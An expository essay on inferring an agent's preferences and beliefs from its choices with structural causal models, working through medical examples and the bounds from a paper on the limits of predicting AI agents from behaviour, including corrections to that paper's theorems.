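# Inferring an agent's preferences and beliefs from its choices when it knows things the observer does not

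## What the agent sees, what the observer sees, and what neither sees

People who study decisions often infer what an agent wants and believes from its choices. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists do this to find out how likely somebody thinks an event is, and artificial intelligence researchers do it to predict how a trained system will act in untested settings. The classic method goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, and *Subjective inference* (2025) lists its requirements. Each event has a security that pays one dollar if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, the agent prefers a dollar to nothing, and an analyst sees how the agent ranks the securities when they are free. An agent that ranks the rain security above the no-rain security thinks rain is more likely than no rain.

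This relies on the observer knowing what every option yields in every event. Outside the laboratory, the agent usually knows things about its options that the observer does not, so quite different aims and beliefs can lead to the same choice.

Suppose a doctor gives a drug to some patients with a disease and withholds it from others. The doctor measures each patient's blood pressure before deciding, but the hospital's records list only whether each patient took the drug and whether they survived. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the rest, yet the doctor gives it to only 29% of patients. The drug would have killed most of the patients who did not get it, so the doctor may care only about survival and be right about the drug. An observer who sees only the records, however, might conclude that the doctor cares about something besides survival, such as cost,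 or has a mistaken belief about the drug. To work out what the observer can infer from the records about the doctor's aims and beliefs, we have to specify exactly who sees what.

### Structural causal models

The standard tool for this is a structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables, a set of background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The doctor's figures come from a model used as a running example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021). Blood pressure is a recorded variable in that paper, but the observer here does not see it.

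The variables are high blood pressure Z, the drug X and survival Y, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. One background variable, R, is a natural resistance to the disease, which 25% of patients have. Three more, Uz, Ux and Uy, are independent sources of chance that equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The functions are:

```
Z = 1 if R = 1 and Uz = 1, otherwise 0
X = Z if Ux = 1, otherwise 1 − Z
Y = R                             when X = 1
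Y = 1 if R = Uy, otherwise 0      when X = 0
```

Nearly all resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and no other patients do. The doctor prescribes according to the blood pressure reading nine times in ten. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the background values that lead to it. In this model, 29% of patients take the drug and 21.5% take it and survive, so the survival rate among those who take it is 0.215/0.29, or 74%, as in the records.

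An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y in the altered model. If a health official forced everyone to take the drug, the resistant 25% of patients would survive and the rest would die. If the official banned it, 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40% would survive. The drug lowers average survival by 15 percentage points, but in the records, survival is 42 points higher among patients who took it than among those who did not. This discrepancy is due to confounding, because resistance raises the chance of survival and also raises blood pressure, which makes patients more likely to get the drug.

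### The agent's own model

So far the model describes only the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes the agent in the same terms. The paper is about AI systems, but its definitions are not specific to machines.

The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each decision for each value of the inputs the agent sees. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of a utility variable Y scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average is calculated under the agent's subjective model, a second structural causal model that represents how the agent believes the world works and can differ from the true model. An agent is grounded if its subjective model gives the true distribution of outcomes for each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

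What the observer would most like to know is the preference gap, the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, given the inputs c:

gap(x over x′, given c) = E[Y | do(x), c] − E[Y | do(x′), c]

with both terms computed in the subjective model. Suppose the doctor's subjective model is the true one and utility is survival. For a patient with high blood pressure the gap in favour of the drug is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Among patients with normal blood pressure only about 1.6% are resistant, so the gap is 0.016 − 0.307, or about −0.29. A doctor like this should treat every patient in the first group and none in the second, and the doctor in the example does so apart from a lapse one time in ten. A colleague with the same beliefs and no blood pressure cuff would face a gap of −0.15 for every patient and would never prescribe the drug at all. Same aims, same model of the disease, different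 inputs, and quite different records.

A "subjective model" describes an agent's behaviour, not its inner workings, so two agents with entirely different machinery could share one. Bellot and colleagues borrow this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates *as if* it believed that low temperatures make food scarce, and this description helps predict what bears do, whatever goes on inside them.

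Even on the "as if" reading, an agent has to behave coherently enough for such a model to exist. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, covers theoretical work on when a person's choices fit expected utility maximisation under a single subjective causal model. That model is harder to identify when the analyst sees only choices among actions, as the doctor's observer does, than when the analyst can ask for preferences over arbitrary interventions. Whether real people meet the condition is an empirical question, and the review describes a test by Ambuehl and Huang. They ask subjects for their probabilities under every possible intervention on a set of variables, then check whether any weighted average of causal diagrams could produce the answers. An observer who attributes a subjective model to a given agent is therefore making an assumption, though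 often a reasonable one.

### Where a hidden variable can sit

A causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version for agents, the causal influence diagram, which marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. A variable the observer does not see can be in three places in such a diagram, and each causes a different problem.

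It can be a background cause that neither party sees. The diagram is

U → Z,  U → Y,  Z → Y,  X → Y

with no arrow from U to the decision X. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system. Z is blood pressure, Y is the health outcome, and U covers things like a patient's fitness and attitude to health. The observer has the joint distribution of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, and the system has learned that distribution correctly. Now some patients start on a second drug that fixes Z at 1, a shift in how blood pressure comes about. Bellot and colleagues write down two models that agree on everything the observer has recorded. Working their equations through, average utility after the shift is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0 in one model, against 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. The observer does not know which of them is the system's subjective model,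 and so cannot tell which treatment it would choose. Note that the agent has no secret information about any patient here. The uncertainty is about how its model fills in a variable that it has never seen either.

A private input is a variable that the agent uses in choosing and the observer does not record. The doctor's blood pressure reading is one:

R → Z,  Z → X,  R → Y,  X → Y

with Z missing from the records. Now an arrow does run into the decision from something the observer lacks, and it carries the influence of R along with it. Which variables count as hidden therefore depends on who is looking. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make the point with physicians, some of whom can consult a patient's DNA and some of whom cannot; neither group has the "right" list of background variables.

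Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example of their own, in which a doctor acts on age, which the records omit. This doctor gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Suppose patients are spread evenly along an age scale from 0 to 1. Treatment 0 cures everyone below 0.4, and treatment 1 cures everyone below a somewhat lower age, say 0.3. In the records treatment 1 has a recovery rate of 37.5% and treatment 0 a rate of zero, yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 only 30%. The doctor gives treatment 1 to patients aged between 0.3 and 0.4, whom only treatment 0 would cure, and a doctor with correct beliefs who wanted recoveries would not do that. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that such a decision-maker may be inefficient or may have other goals. In both hospitals the records favour the treatment that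 is worse on average, but only the first doctor is choosing well, so the direction of the association doesn't show whether a doctor is choosing well.

The last place is the utility itself. The agent maximises some Y\*, and the observer records a different variable Y:

X → Y\*,  X → Y

A doctor's Y\* might be survival minus a weighted cost. In Bellot and colleagues' version, an AI system maximises its own notion of disease progression, while the observer records a biomarker. If the observer assumes nothing about how Y and Y\* are related, the preference gap can take any value.

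Information can be missing in more than one of these places at once. In the opening example, the doctor never sees resistance directly, the observer sees neither resistance nor blood pressure, and the records contain nothing about what the doctor values. The gaps of 0.3 and −0.29 rest on the assumption that the doctor values survival.

### Identified, bounded and unconstrained quantities

A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every structural causal model that fits the data and the assumptions. It is bounded, or partially identified, if its value varies across those models but over less than the logically possible range. If it varies over the whole range, the data leave it unconstrained. Adding more patients does not narrow the range, because all of these models already match the exact distribution of the data.

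The effect of the drug illustrates the first two. Suppose the records did include blood pressure, and the observer knew that resistance influences the prescription only through it. Then the observer could compare patients with equal readings and average over the readings to get 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, the correct value of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), so the effect is identified. Without the blood pressure column, the effect is only bounded, as the next paragraphs show. Among patients who took the drug and survived, the share who would have died without it is an unconstrained quantity. It is 30% in the model, but according to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), data on treatment and outcome alone do not restrict it, so the observer could not rule out 0% or 100%.

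The bound on the effect of the drug needs no assumption about what the hidden variables are or how many there are. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, credits it to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990). To derive it, split the patients by what they actually received. The probability of outcome y if everyone gets x is

P(y | do(x)) = P(patient got x, and has y under x) + P(patient did not get x, and would have y under x)

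For patients who got x, the outcome under x is the one in the records, so the first term is P(y, x). Nobody has observed the second term. It is the probability of an event that happens only to patients who did not get x, so it is at least 0 and at most 1 − P(x). Therefore

P(y, x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x) + 1 − P(x)

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gets the same result by setting the unobserved conditional probability to 0 and then to 1. The derivation assumes nothing about how patients came to get x, so the bound holds under any amount of confounding, as *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) points out.

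For the doctor's drug, P(y, x) = 0.215 and P(x) = 0.29. If everyone took it, the survival rate would lie between 0.215 and 0.215 + 0.71 = 0.925. The true value, 0.25, is near the bottom of this range. The observer cannot tighten either bound without further assumptions, because the records are the same whether all of the 71% who went untreated would have died on the drug, which gives 0.215, or all would have survived, which gives 0.925.

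The interval always has width 1 − P(x), so the bound is loose for decisions the agent rarely takes. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives an example with three treatments, where the interval for one treatment has width 0.573, and an example with four, where the interval for one treatment runs from 0.023 to 0.882, a width of 0.859.

The bounds are wider when we compare two treatments. The same calculation for withholding the drug gives a survival rate between 0.227 and 0.517, so the effect of the drug on survival lies between 0.215 − 0.517 = −0.302 and 0.925 − 0.227 = 0.698. That interval has length 1, half of the logically possible range from −1 to 1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) remarks that such bounds often cover zero. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, they always do. The lower end is P(y, x) − P(x) − P(y, x′), where x′ is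 the other treatment, and it cannot be positive because P(y, x) is never more than P(x). The same argument with the treatments swapped shows that the upper end cannot be negative. So records of treatment and outcome, however extensive, never establish by themselves which of two treatments is better on average. An observer therefore cannot conclude from the 74% and the 32% alone that the doctor has bad aims or bad beliefs, because that conclusion also requires the premise that the drug works.

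Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give a smaller example that clearly shows the gap between records and effects. Half the patients take a drug, and half of each group recover. In one model that fits these data, the drug does nothing, and giving it to everyone yields a recovery rate of 1/2. In another that fits equally well, the rate would be 3/4, the top of the interval (1/4 + 1 − 1/2). Their causal hierarchy theorem generalises this: for almost every structural causal model, there are others that match it on all the data from passive observation but differ from it on the results of some intervention. This is because data from one regime depend on the functions and the background distribution only through the joint distribution they produce, and many combinations produce the same one. A new regime replaces one of the functions and brings out differences among the rest.

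A subjective model is also a structural causal model, so the theorem applies to it too. An observer who knows exactly what an agent expects from each of its decisions in one environment does not, in general, know what the agent would expect from those decisions after a shift.

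## Bounds on preferences and beliefs when the observer records every input

The observer's task is easiest when the agent has no private inputs and the records include the utility it maximises. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can learn in this case. Their observer knows the average outcome of each decision the agent could take, and wants to predict what the agent will do after a shift. Often the observer can only bound the agent's preferences, because a shift can create combinations of circumstances that have never occurred, and the observer doesn't know what the agent's subjective model predicts for them.

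### Grounded agents and predictable agents

Let d be a decision, P_d the distribution of all the recorded variables under do(d), and E_d the average under P_d. A grounded agent's subjective model has the same P_d as the real world for every d. Memorising records is not enough to meet this requirement, because it concerns the effects of decisions. In the opening example, a system that had only memorised the hospital's records would expect 74% of patients to survive with the drug and 32% without it. A grounded system would expect 25% to survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

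An agent can be grounded even if the functions inside its subjective model are wrong. For example, two grounded agents can disagree completely about why patients with high blood pressure recover, as long as they agree on how many recover under each treatment.

Bellot and colleagues think grounding might be a reasonable assumption for a system that developers trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question. There is also some theoretical support for the idea that capable agents have a model at all: Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise to goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model. That is weaker than grounding, which requires the model to be exactly right about everything on record. (Bellot and colleagues also derive looser bounds for agents that are only roughly grounded,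 or that only roughly maximise utility.)

Now suppose a shift occurs and the agent knows about it. The observer considers every subjective model that fits the data and the assumptions. The agent is weakly predictable in context c if some decision d′ has lower expected utility than some other decision d in all of these models, that is, if

minimum over models of gap(d over d′, given c) > 0

The observer then knows that the agent will not choose d′. This is useful when d′ is the dangerous option, even if the observer can't tell which of the remaining decisions the agent will take. The agent is strongly predictable if one decision beats all the others in every model. With only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

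### Theorem 1: fixing a variable

The simplest shift is do(z), which fixes a variable Z at the value z, as the second drug in the medical example fixes blood pressure. The quantity to bound is the utility the agent expects from decision d, in context c, once Z is fixed. By the definition of a conditional average, this is

E[Y | do(z, d), c] = E[Y · 1(c) | do(z, d)] / P(c | do(z, d))

where 1(c) equals 1 for cases in context c and 0 for all others.

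The cases fall into two groups, those where Z would have been z anyway and those where it would not. In the first group, fixing Z at z leaves the contexts and utilities as they were before the shift, and because the agent is grounded, its expectations match the records. This group contributes a = E_d[Y | c, z] · P_d(c, z) to the numerator and b = P_d(c, z) to the denominator.

The second group makes up a share 1 − P_d(z) of all cases. Nobody has ever seen these cases with Z at z, so the agent could believe anything about them. Let m be the share of all cases that belong to this group and would end up in context c, and let y be their average utility. Then

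E[Y | do(z, d), c] = (a + m·y) / (b + m)

with m anywhere from 0 to 1 − P_d(z) and y anywhere from 0 to 1. The ratio is smallest when y = 0 and m is as large as possible, because this adds the most cases with no utility. It is largest when y = 1 and m is again as large as possible. This gives

low(d) = a / (b + 1 − P_d(z))

high(d) = (a + 1 − P_d(z)) / (b + 1 − P_d(z))

The gap between d and d′ is therefore at least low(d) − high(d′). By Theorem 1, the agent is weakly predictable under do(z) in context c if and only if this difference is positive for some pair of decisions. The "if" part follows directly from the lower bound.

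The "only if" part requires a single model that fits the data and reaches both low(d) and high(d′). To construct one, Bellot and colleagues start with any model that fits the data and leave it unchanged for background values at which Z would have been z anyway. For all other background values, they add a rule that applies only when something forces Z to z. Under this rule, the context becomes c, and utility is 0 under d and 1 under d′. The rule covers combinations that never arose in the original environment, so the altered model fits the data just as well, and its gap is exactly low(d) − high(d′). Swapping the 0 and the 1 gives a model with the largest possible gap. Because both models fit the data, no analysis of the same data could tighten these bounds.

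The paper contains two slips. The model in the proof of Theorem 2, which uses the same construction, omits the condition that something has forced Z to z. Without that condition, the new rule would also change outcomes in the original environment, and the model would no longer fit the data. A later proof in the appendix includes the condition. The second slip is in a remark on strong predictability, which replaces "for some d" with "for all d" in Theorem 1. The resulting statement describes a decision d′ that loses to every alternative. Strong predictability requires swapping the roles of d and d′, so that one decision's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other decision.

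### The medical example in full

The medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The background variable U takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability, and blood pressure Z is 1 when U is 1 or 4. Here are the two models that Bellot and colleagues compare, with the conditions for recovery (Y = 1) written out:

```
Model A
treatment 0:  Z = 1 and U = 4,              or  Z = 0 and U is 1, 3 or 4
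treatment 1:  Z = 1 and U is not 2,         or  Z = 0 and U is 2 or 4

Model B
treatment 0:  Z = 1 and U is not 1,         or  Z = 0 and U is 3 or 4
treatment 1:  Z = 1 and U is 1 or 4,        or  Z = 0 and U is 1 or 2
```

The table applies these rules to each type of patient, first in the original environment and then with Z fixed at 1. Each pair of numbers shows the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

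| U | Z before the shift | Outcomes before the shift, both models | Z fixed at 1, model A | Z fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Before the shift, the models give the same outcomes for every patient. Treatment 1 cures 60% and treatment 0 cures 40%, so a grounded system prefers treatment 1, with a gap of 0.2. After the shift, the models still give the same outcomes for patients 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but they differ on the other three. These differences make treatment 1 better in model A and treatment 0 better in model B.

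To get the bounds, note that there is no context variable here, so P_d(c, z) is just P_d(z) and both denominators equal 1. Two patients in five have Z = 1 under either treatment. Treatment 1 cures both of them and treatment 0 cures one. Therefore

low(1) = 0.4,  high(1) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

low(0) = 0.2,  high(0) = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the first minimum. Neither model reaches the second, since the gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.6 in model A. But we could change model A, without affecting anything on record, so that patient 2 also recovers under treatment 1 with Z fixed at 1. Treatment 1 would then cure everyone, treatment 0 would still cure 20%, and the gap would be −0.8.

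So the gap in favour of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The bounds contain no information about which models are likely, so we can't conclude that the system probably prefers treatment 1 just because most of this range is above zero. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation and contrast their method with that of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who give each theory a probability in light of the data. An observer with good reasons to think some subjective models are more natural than others could do the same and get sharper predictions, but the predictions would be only as reliable as those reasons.

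### When the observer can rule out a decision

With no context variables and a yes-or-no utility, the minimum gap simplifies to

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0) − 1

The first term is at most P_d(z) and the second is at most P_d′(z). So the observer can rule out d′ only if

P_d(z) + P_d′(z) > 1

In the medical example the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the observer could not have ruled out a treatment, whatever the recovery rates. Even if treatment 1 had cured every recorded patient with Z = 1 and treatment 0 had cured none, the minimum gap would have been 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. This is because 60% of patients have never had the blood pressure they are about to have.

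The bounds on the drug's effect in the opening example come from the same arithmetic, with the treatment in place of Z. Each patient in that example got either the drug or no drug, so the two probabilities added up to 1 and the interval always included zero. Here the observer has a full distribution for each decision, so the sum can be as high as 2.

For a more favourable case, suppose that 90% of patients have Z = z under either decision, and that among them d succeeds 90% of the time and d′ succeeds 20% of the time. Then

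low(d) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

high(d′) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28

and the minimum gap is 0.53. Whatever the agent believes about the remaining 10% of patients, it will not choose d′. In general, if a share p of patients have Z = z under both decisions, the observer can rule out d′ when the difference in success rates exceeds (1 − p)/p. That is 11 percentage points when p is 0.9 and 67 points when p is 0.6, and at 0.5 or below no difference is large enough. These thresholds assume that the observer knows the distributions exactly. Bellot and colleagues state their guarantees for unlimited data and advise caution with small samples.

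A third decision, with a success rate of 85% among the patients with Z = z, shows the difference between weak and strong predictability. Its expected utility after the shift lies between 0.765 and 0.865, and d's lies between 0.81 and 0.91. The observer can still rule out d′ but can't tell which of the other two the agent prefers, because their ranges overlap. If the third decision's success rate were 75%, its upper bound would be 0.775, below d's lower bound of 0.81, and the observer would know that the agent will choose d.

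Contexts make prediction harder in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the agent also sees the patient's age group, and the observer wants to predict its decision for one group. Assume the same 90% and 20% success rates within the group, and that P(c, z) is the same for both decisions. Then the observer can rule out d′ only if

P(c, z) × (0.9 − 0.2) > 1 − 0.9

which means that at least a seventh of all patients must be in this age group with Z = z. If only 9% of all patients are, the minimum gap falls from 0.53 to about −0.19. The reason is the extreme model from the proof, in which every patient whose blood pressure changes also ends up in context c and so can outnumber the familiar patients there. For an age group that is absurd, because no drug changes anyone's age. An observer who knew that Z has no effect on age, and that 90% of the group have Z = z, could discard such models and get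 back the gap of 0.53. But Theorem 1 uses no causal knowledge of this kind.

### More environments and less specific shifts

An observer can also get better bounds by watching the agent in more environments. Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments. In some of them, experimenters have already fixed part of what the shift will fix. Each environment gives a lower bound on the utility the agent expects from d and an upper bound on the utility it expects from d′. The observer takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which can come from different environments.

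Suppose the shift will fix two things at once, normal blood pressure and a low-salt diet. In the original environment half the patients have normal blood pressure and 90% eat little salt, independently, so 45% have both. If d succeeds for 90% of this group and d′ for 20%, the minimum gap is

0.45 × 0.9 − (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55) = −0.235

and the observer can't rule out d′. Now add an environment in which everyone takes a drug that normalises blood pressure. There, 90% of patients already have both properties. If the success rates in this larger group are again 90% and 20%, the calculation is the one from the earlier example, and the minimum gap is 0.53. The experiment did not include the full shift, but it left only 10% of patients for the agent to have untested beliefs about. An experiment that fixed both properties would have left none, and the gap would be identified.

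Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment where experimenters have fixed part of Z never gives a worse bound than the original environment. They describe the combined bound as tight for any number of environments, but they prove this only for two environments that together fix everything the shift fixes.

Theorem 3, by contrast, covers the case where the agent learns that the process that produces Z has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the agent interprets the change. For instance, a hospital might tell a system that patients elsewhere have different blood pressure for reasons the hospital cannot specify. In this case the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the data, so the observer can never rule out a decision.

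The proof, which Bellot and colleagues write out for yes-or-no variables, sorts patients into four types: those who always recover, those who never do, those who recover only if Z = 1, and those who recover only if Z = 0. A model can fit the data without any patients who always recover, because a patient who recovered with Z = 1 might recover only at that value, and likewise for Z = 0. The shift could then give each patient in this model a value of Z at which they don't recover, and the success rate would be zero. Similarly, a model without any patients who never recover can fit the data and produce a success rate of one after a shift.

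Both extremes can happen together, for example, under a shift that reverses everybody's blood pressure. Patients 1 and 4 in the medical example would go from 1 to 0, and the rest from 0 to 1. No patient would then be in a state that anyone has observed, so a subjective model could have everyone recover under one treatment and nobody under the other and still agree with all the data. The bounds in Theorem 1 are informative only because some patients keep the value of Z they had when a shift fixes Z at a known value.

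Often the observer's knowledge is somewhere in between, and it knows how common each value of the covariates (the agent's recorded inputs) will be after the shift, but not why. Theorem 4 covers this case if the agent also has this information and the shift affects only variables among its inputs. Bellot and colleagues imagine that developers built the medical system mainly on data from young patients, 40% of whom had Z = 1, and that a hospital is considering using it for older patients, 90% of whom do. The system now receives blood pressure as an input, and the question is what it prefers for a patient with Z = 1.

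The derivation relies on the fact that once a patient's blood pressure is 1, how it got there makes no difference to the effect of the treatment. Anyone who has Z = 1 after the shift and recovers would therefore also recover if an intervention set Z to 1. The earlier upper bounds apply, so these patients make up at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 of the population under treatment 1, and at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 under treatment 0. The same reasoning limits the patients who have Z = 1 and don't recover to 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 under treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 under treatment 0. Since 90% of patients have Z = 1, at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 have it and recover under treatment 1, and at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 do under treatment 0. Dividing by 0.9 turns these into rates among patients with Z = 1:

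gap(1 over 0) ≥ (0.3 − 0.8) / 0.9 ≈ −0.56

gap(0 over 1) ≥ (0.1 − 1) / 0.9 = −1

These match the values of −0.55 and −1 in the paper, up to rounding. The general formula, in the form that the appendix proves, is

gap(d over d′, given c) ≥ 1 − [2 + E_d′[Y | c] · P_d′(c) − E_d[Y | c] · P_d(c) + P_d(c) − 2P_d(z)] / Pσ(c)

where Pσ(c) is the probability of context c after the shift. In the main text, the terms P_d(c) and 2P_d(z) have the wrong signs. That version would give −1.44 for the first gap, which is impossible for a difference between two numbers in the range from 0 to 1.

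Bellot and colleagues note that the bounds in Theorem 4 are valid but not always the best available. For example, the second bound above allows recovered patients with Z = 1 to make up the whole population, although only 90% of patients have Z = 1. Capping their share at 0.9 improves the bound from −1 to (0.1 − 0.9)/0.9, or about −0.89. If all patients had Z = 1 after the shift, the formula would give −0.4 and −0.8 again, because the shift would amount to fixing Z at 1.

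In the more favourable example, with 90% of patients at Z = z and success rates of 90% and 20%, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.47/Pσ(z). The observer can rule out d′ in patients with Z = z if more than 47% of patients have that value after the shift. So an observer can sometimes make a prediction without knowing the mechanism of a shift, but does need to know something about its results.

### Beliefs about what would have happened

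Some of the agent's beliefs are about what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Common definitions of fairness and harm depend on such counterfactuals, and Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if an agent believes its decisions are unfair or harmful.

For fairness they adapt a definition from Matt Kusner and colleagues. Let Z be a protected attribute, such as gender, with values z₀ and z₁. The fairness gap for decision d in context c is

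E[Y_{d, z₁} | z₀, c] − E[Y_d | z₀, c]

where both averages come from the subjective model. The second term is the average utility the agent expects from d for people in group z₀. The first is what it thinks the average would have been for *those same people* if they had belonged to group z₁. Bellot and colleagues say that an agent "intends" to be fair if this gap is zero for every decision and context.

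Grounding fixes the second term at its recorded value, E_d[Y | z₀, c]. It places no restriction on the first, since nobody has observed people from group z₀ as members of group z₁. The first term can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and Theorem 5 follows:

−E_d[Y | z₀, c] ≤ fairness gap ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z₀, c]

If a lender's loans work out for 40% of applicants in group z₀, the fairness gap lies between −0.4 and 0.6. The range always has width 1 and includes zero, so however many loans the observer records, it cannot conclude that the agent sees its decisions as unfair, or that the agent sees them as close to fair.

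One response is to use a definition that doesn't depend on counterfactuals about individuals. In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues consider the direct discrimination gap, which compares average utility after setting everyone's attribute to z₁ with average utility after setting it to z₀, with the other inputs fixed at c. They prove bounds on this gap and contrast it with the fairness gap, which they call under-constrained. But the width of the range is 2 − P(c), where P(c) is how common the context is, so it is never below 1. The range also always includes zero, so an observer still can't tell whether the lender thinks it discriminates. For example, if the two groups are equally large, there are no other inputs, and loans work out for 70% of group z₁ and 40% of group z₀, the range is −0.35 to 0.65.

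Harm is more tractable. On the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a formal definition of harm using causal models, and argued that definitions that refer only to what actually happens will miss some harmful actions. For a yes-or-no utility, the expected harm of decision d compared with a baseline decision d₀ is

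harm(d, d₀) = P(Y_{d₀} = 1, Y_d = 0)

or the probability that the baseline would have succeeded and d fails. (Everything here can be conditional on a context c, which the formulas leave out.)

Theorem 6 is meant to bound this belief. The inequality in the paper is

max(0, E[Y_d] + E[Y_{d₀}] − 1) ≤ harm(d, d₀) ≤ min(E[Y_d], E[Y_{d₀}])

This is wrong because these are the standard bounds on the probability that *both* decisions succeed. The proof in the appendix correctly reduces harm to P(Y_{d₀} = 1, Y_d = 0) and cites results by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl for the bounds, but then gives the bounds for a different event. The version Bellot and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning has the same inequality.

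The error is obvious in extreme cases. If d₀ always succeeds and d always fails, then d harms everyone, but the printed inequality gives a harm of exactly 0. If both decisions always succeed, d harms nobody, but the inequality gives a harm of exactly 1.

The correct bounds take two steps. Harm can't be more probable than either of the events it combines, so it is at most E[Y_{d₀}] and at most 1 − E[Y_d]. For the lower bound, everyone for whom the baseline succeeds either also succeeds under d or is harmed by d. The first group is no larger than E[Y_d], so the second must be at least E[Y_{d₀}] − E[Y_d]. Therefore

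max(0, E[Y_{d₀}] − E[Y_d]) ≤ harm(d, d₀) ≤ min(E[Y_{d₀}], 1 − E[Y_d])

Replacing E[Y_d] with 1 − E[Y_d] in the printed inequality gives the same result, so a single substitution repairs the theorem.

In the medical example before any shift, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so the harm of treatment 0 compared with treatment 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The printed inequality gives 0 to 0.4, which allows the harm to be zero even though at least 20% of patients must be worse off under treatment 0. The harm is 0.4 in models A and B, because patients 1 and 2 recover only under treatment 1. For the harm of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0, the printed inequality happens to give the correct range, 0 to 0.4.

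The difference matters most for good treatments. Suppose d cures 95% of patients and the baseline cures 90%. The printed inequality implies that a grounded agent believes d harms between 85% and 90% of patients, but the correct range is 0 to 5%. Anyone who used the printed version to screen AI systems for harmful intentions would flag the ones with the best results.

Theorem 6's claim that behaviour gives partial information about perceived harm still holds after the correction. *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”* (2024) points out that detecting harm doesn't require its exact probability, since a lower bound above zero is enough. The corrected lower bound is above zero exactly when the baseline has a higher success rate than d. But an agent that maximises success would not choose d in that case if the baseline were available. The lower bound is therefore always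 zero for the decision such an agent prefers, and an observer can never prove from success rates alone that the agent thinks it is harming anyone. The observer can sometimes prove that the agent thinks the harm is small, as in the example with 95% and 90%.

### From observed behaviour to the effects of decisions

So far the observer has known P_d for every decision d. Someone who watches an agent doesn't see this directly. The agent follows a policy π, which gives different decisions to different cases, and the observer sees the resulting distribution P_π. Lemma 1 shows how to get from one to the other. Let c stand for the agent's inputs and y for everything else on record apart from the decision. Then

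```
P_d(y, c) = P_d(y | c) · P_d(c)
          = P_d(y | c) · P_π(c)
          = P_π(y | d, c) · P_π(c)
```

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because the agent sees its inputs before deciding, so the decision can't affect them. The third holds because, among cases with the same inputs, the agent's decision depends on nothing else that bears on the outcome. Within each group of identical inputs, the decisions are as good as randomly assigned, so the cases that got d have the same distribution of outcomes that the others would have had under d.

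This calculation gave 25% survival for the drug in the opening example, when the records included blood pressure. It worked because the doctor departed from the usual rule one time in ten, so some patients with normal blood pressure took the drug. If the doctor had always followed the rule, no patients with normal blood pressure would have taken it. These patients make up 76.25% of the total, so the observer would know only that survival if everyone took the drug is between 23.75% and 100%.

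Lemma 1 therefore requires the agent to sometimes take each decision under every combination of inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, since a perfect maximiser always makes the same choice in the same context unless two options tie. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the requirement may be reasonable if a system explores for a while before settling on a course of action. The records would then have to cover the exploration phase or include mistaken choices.

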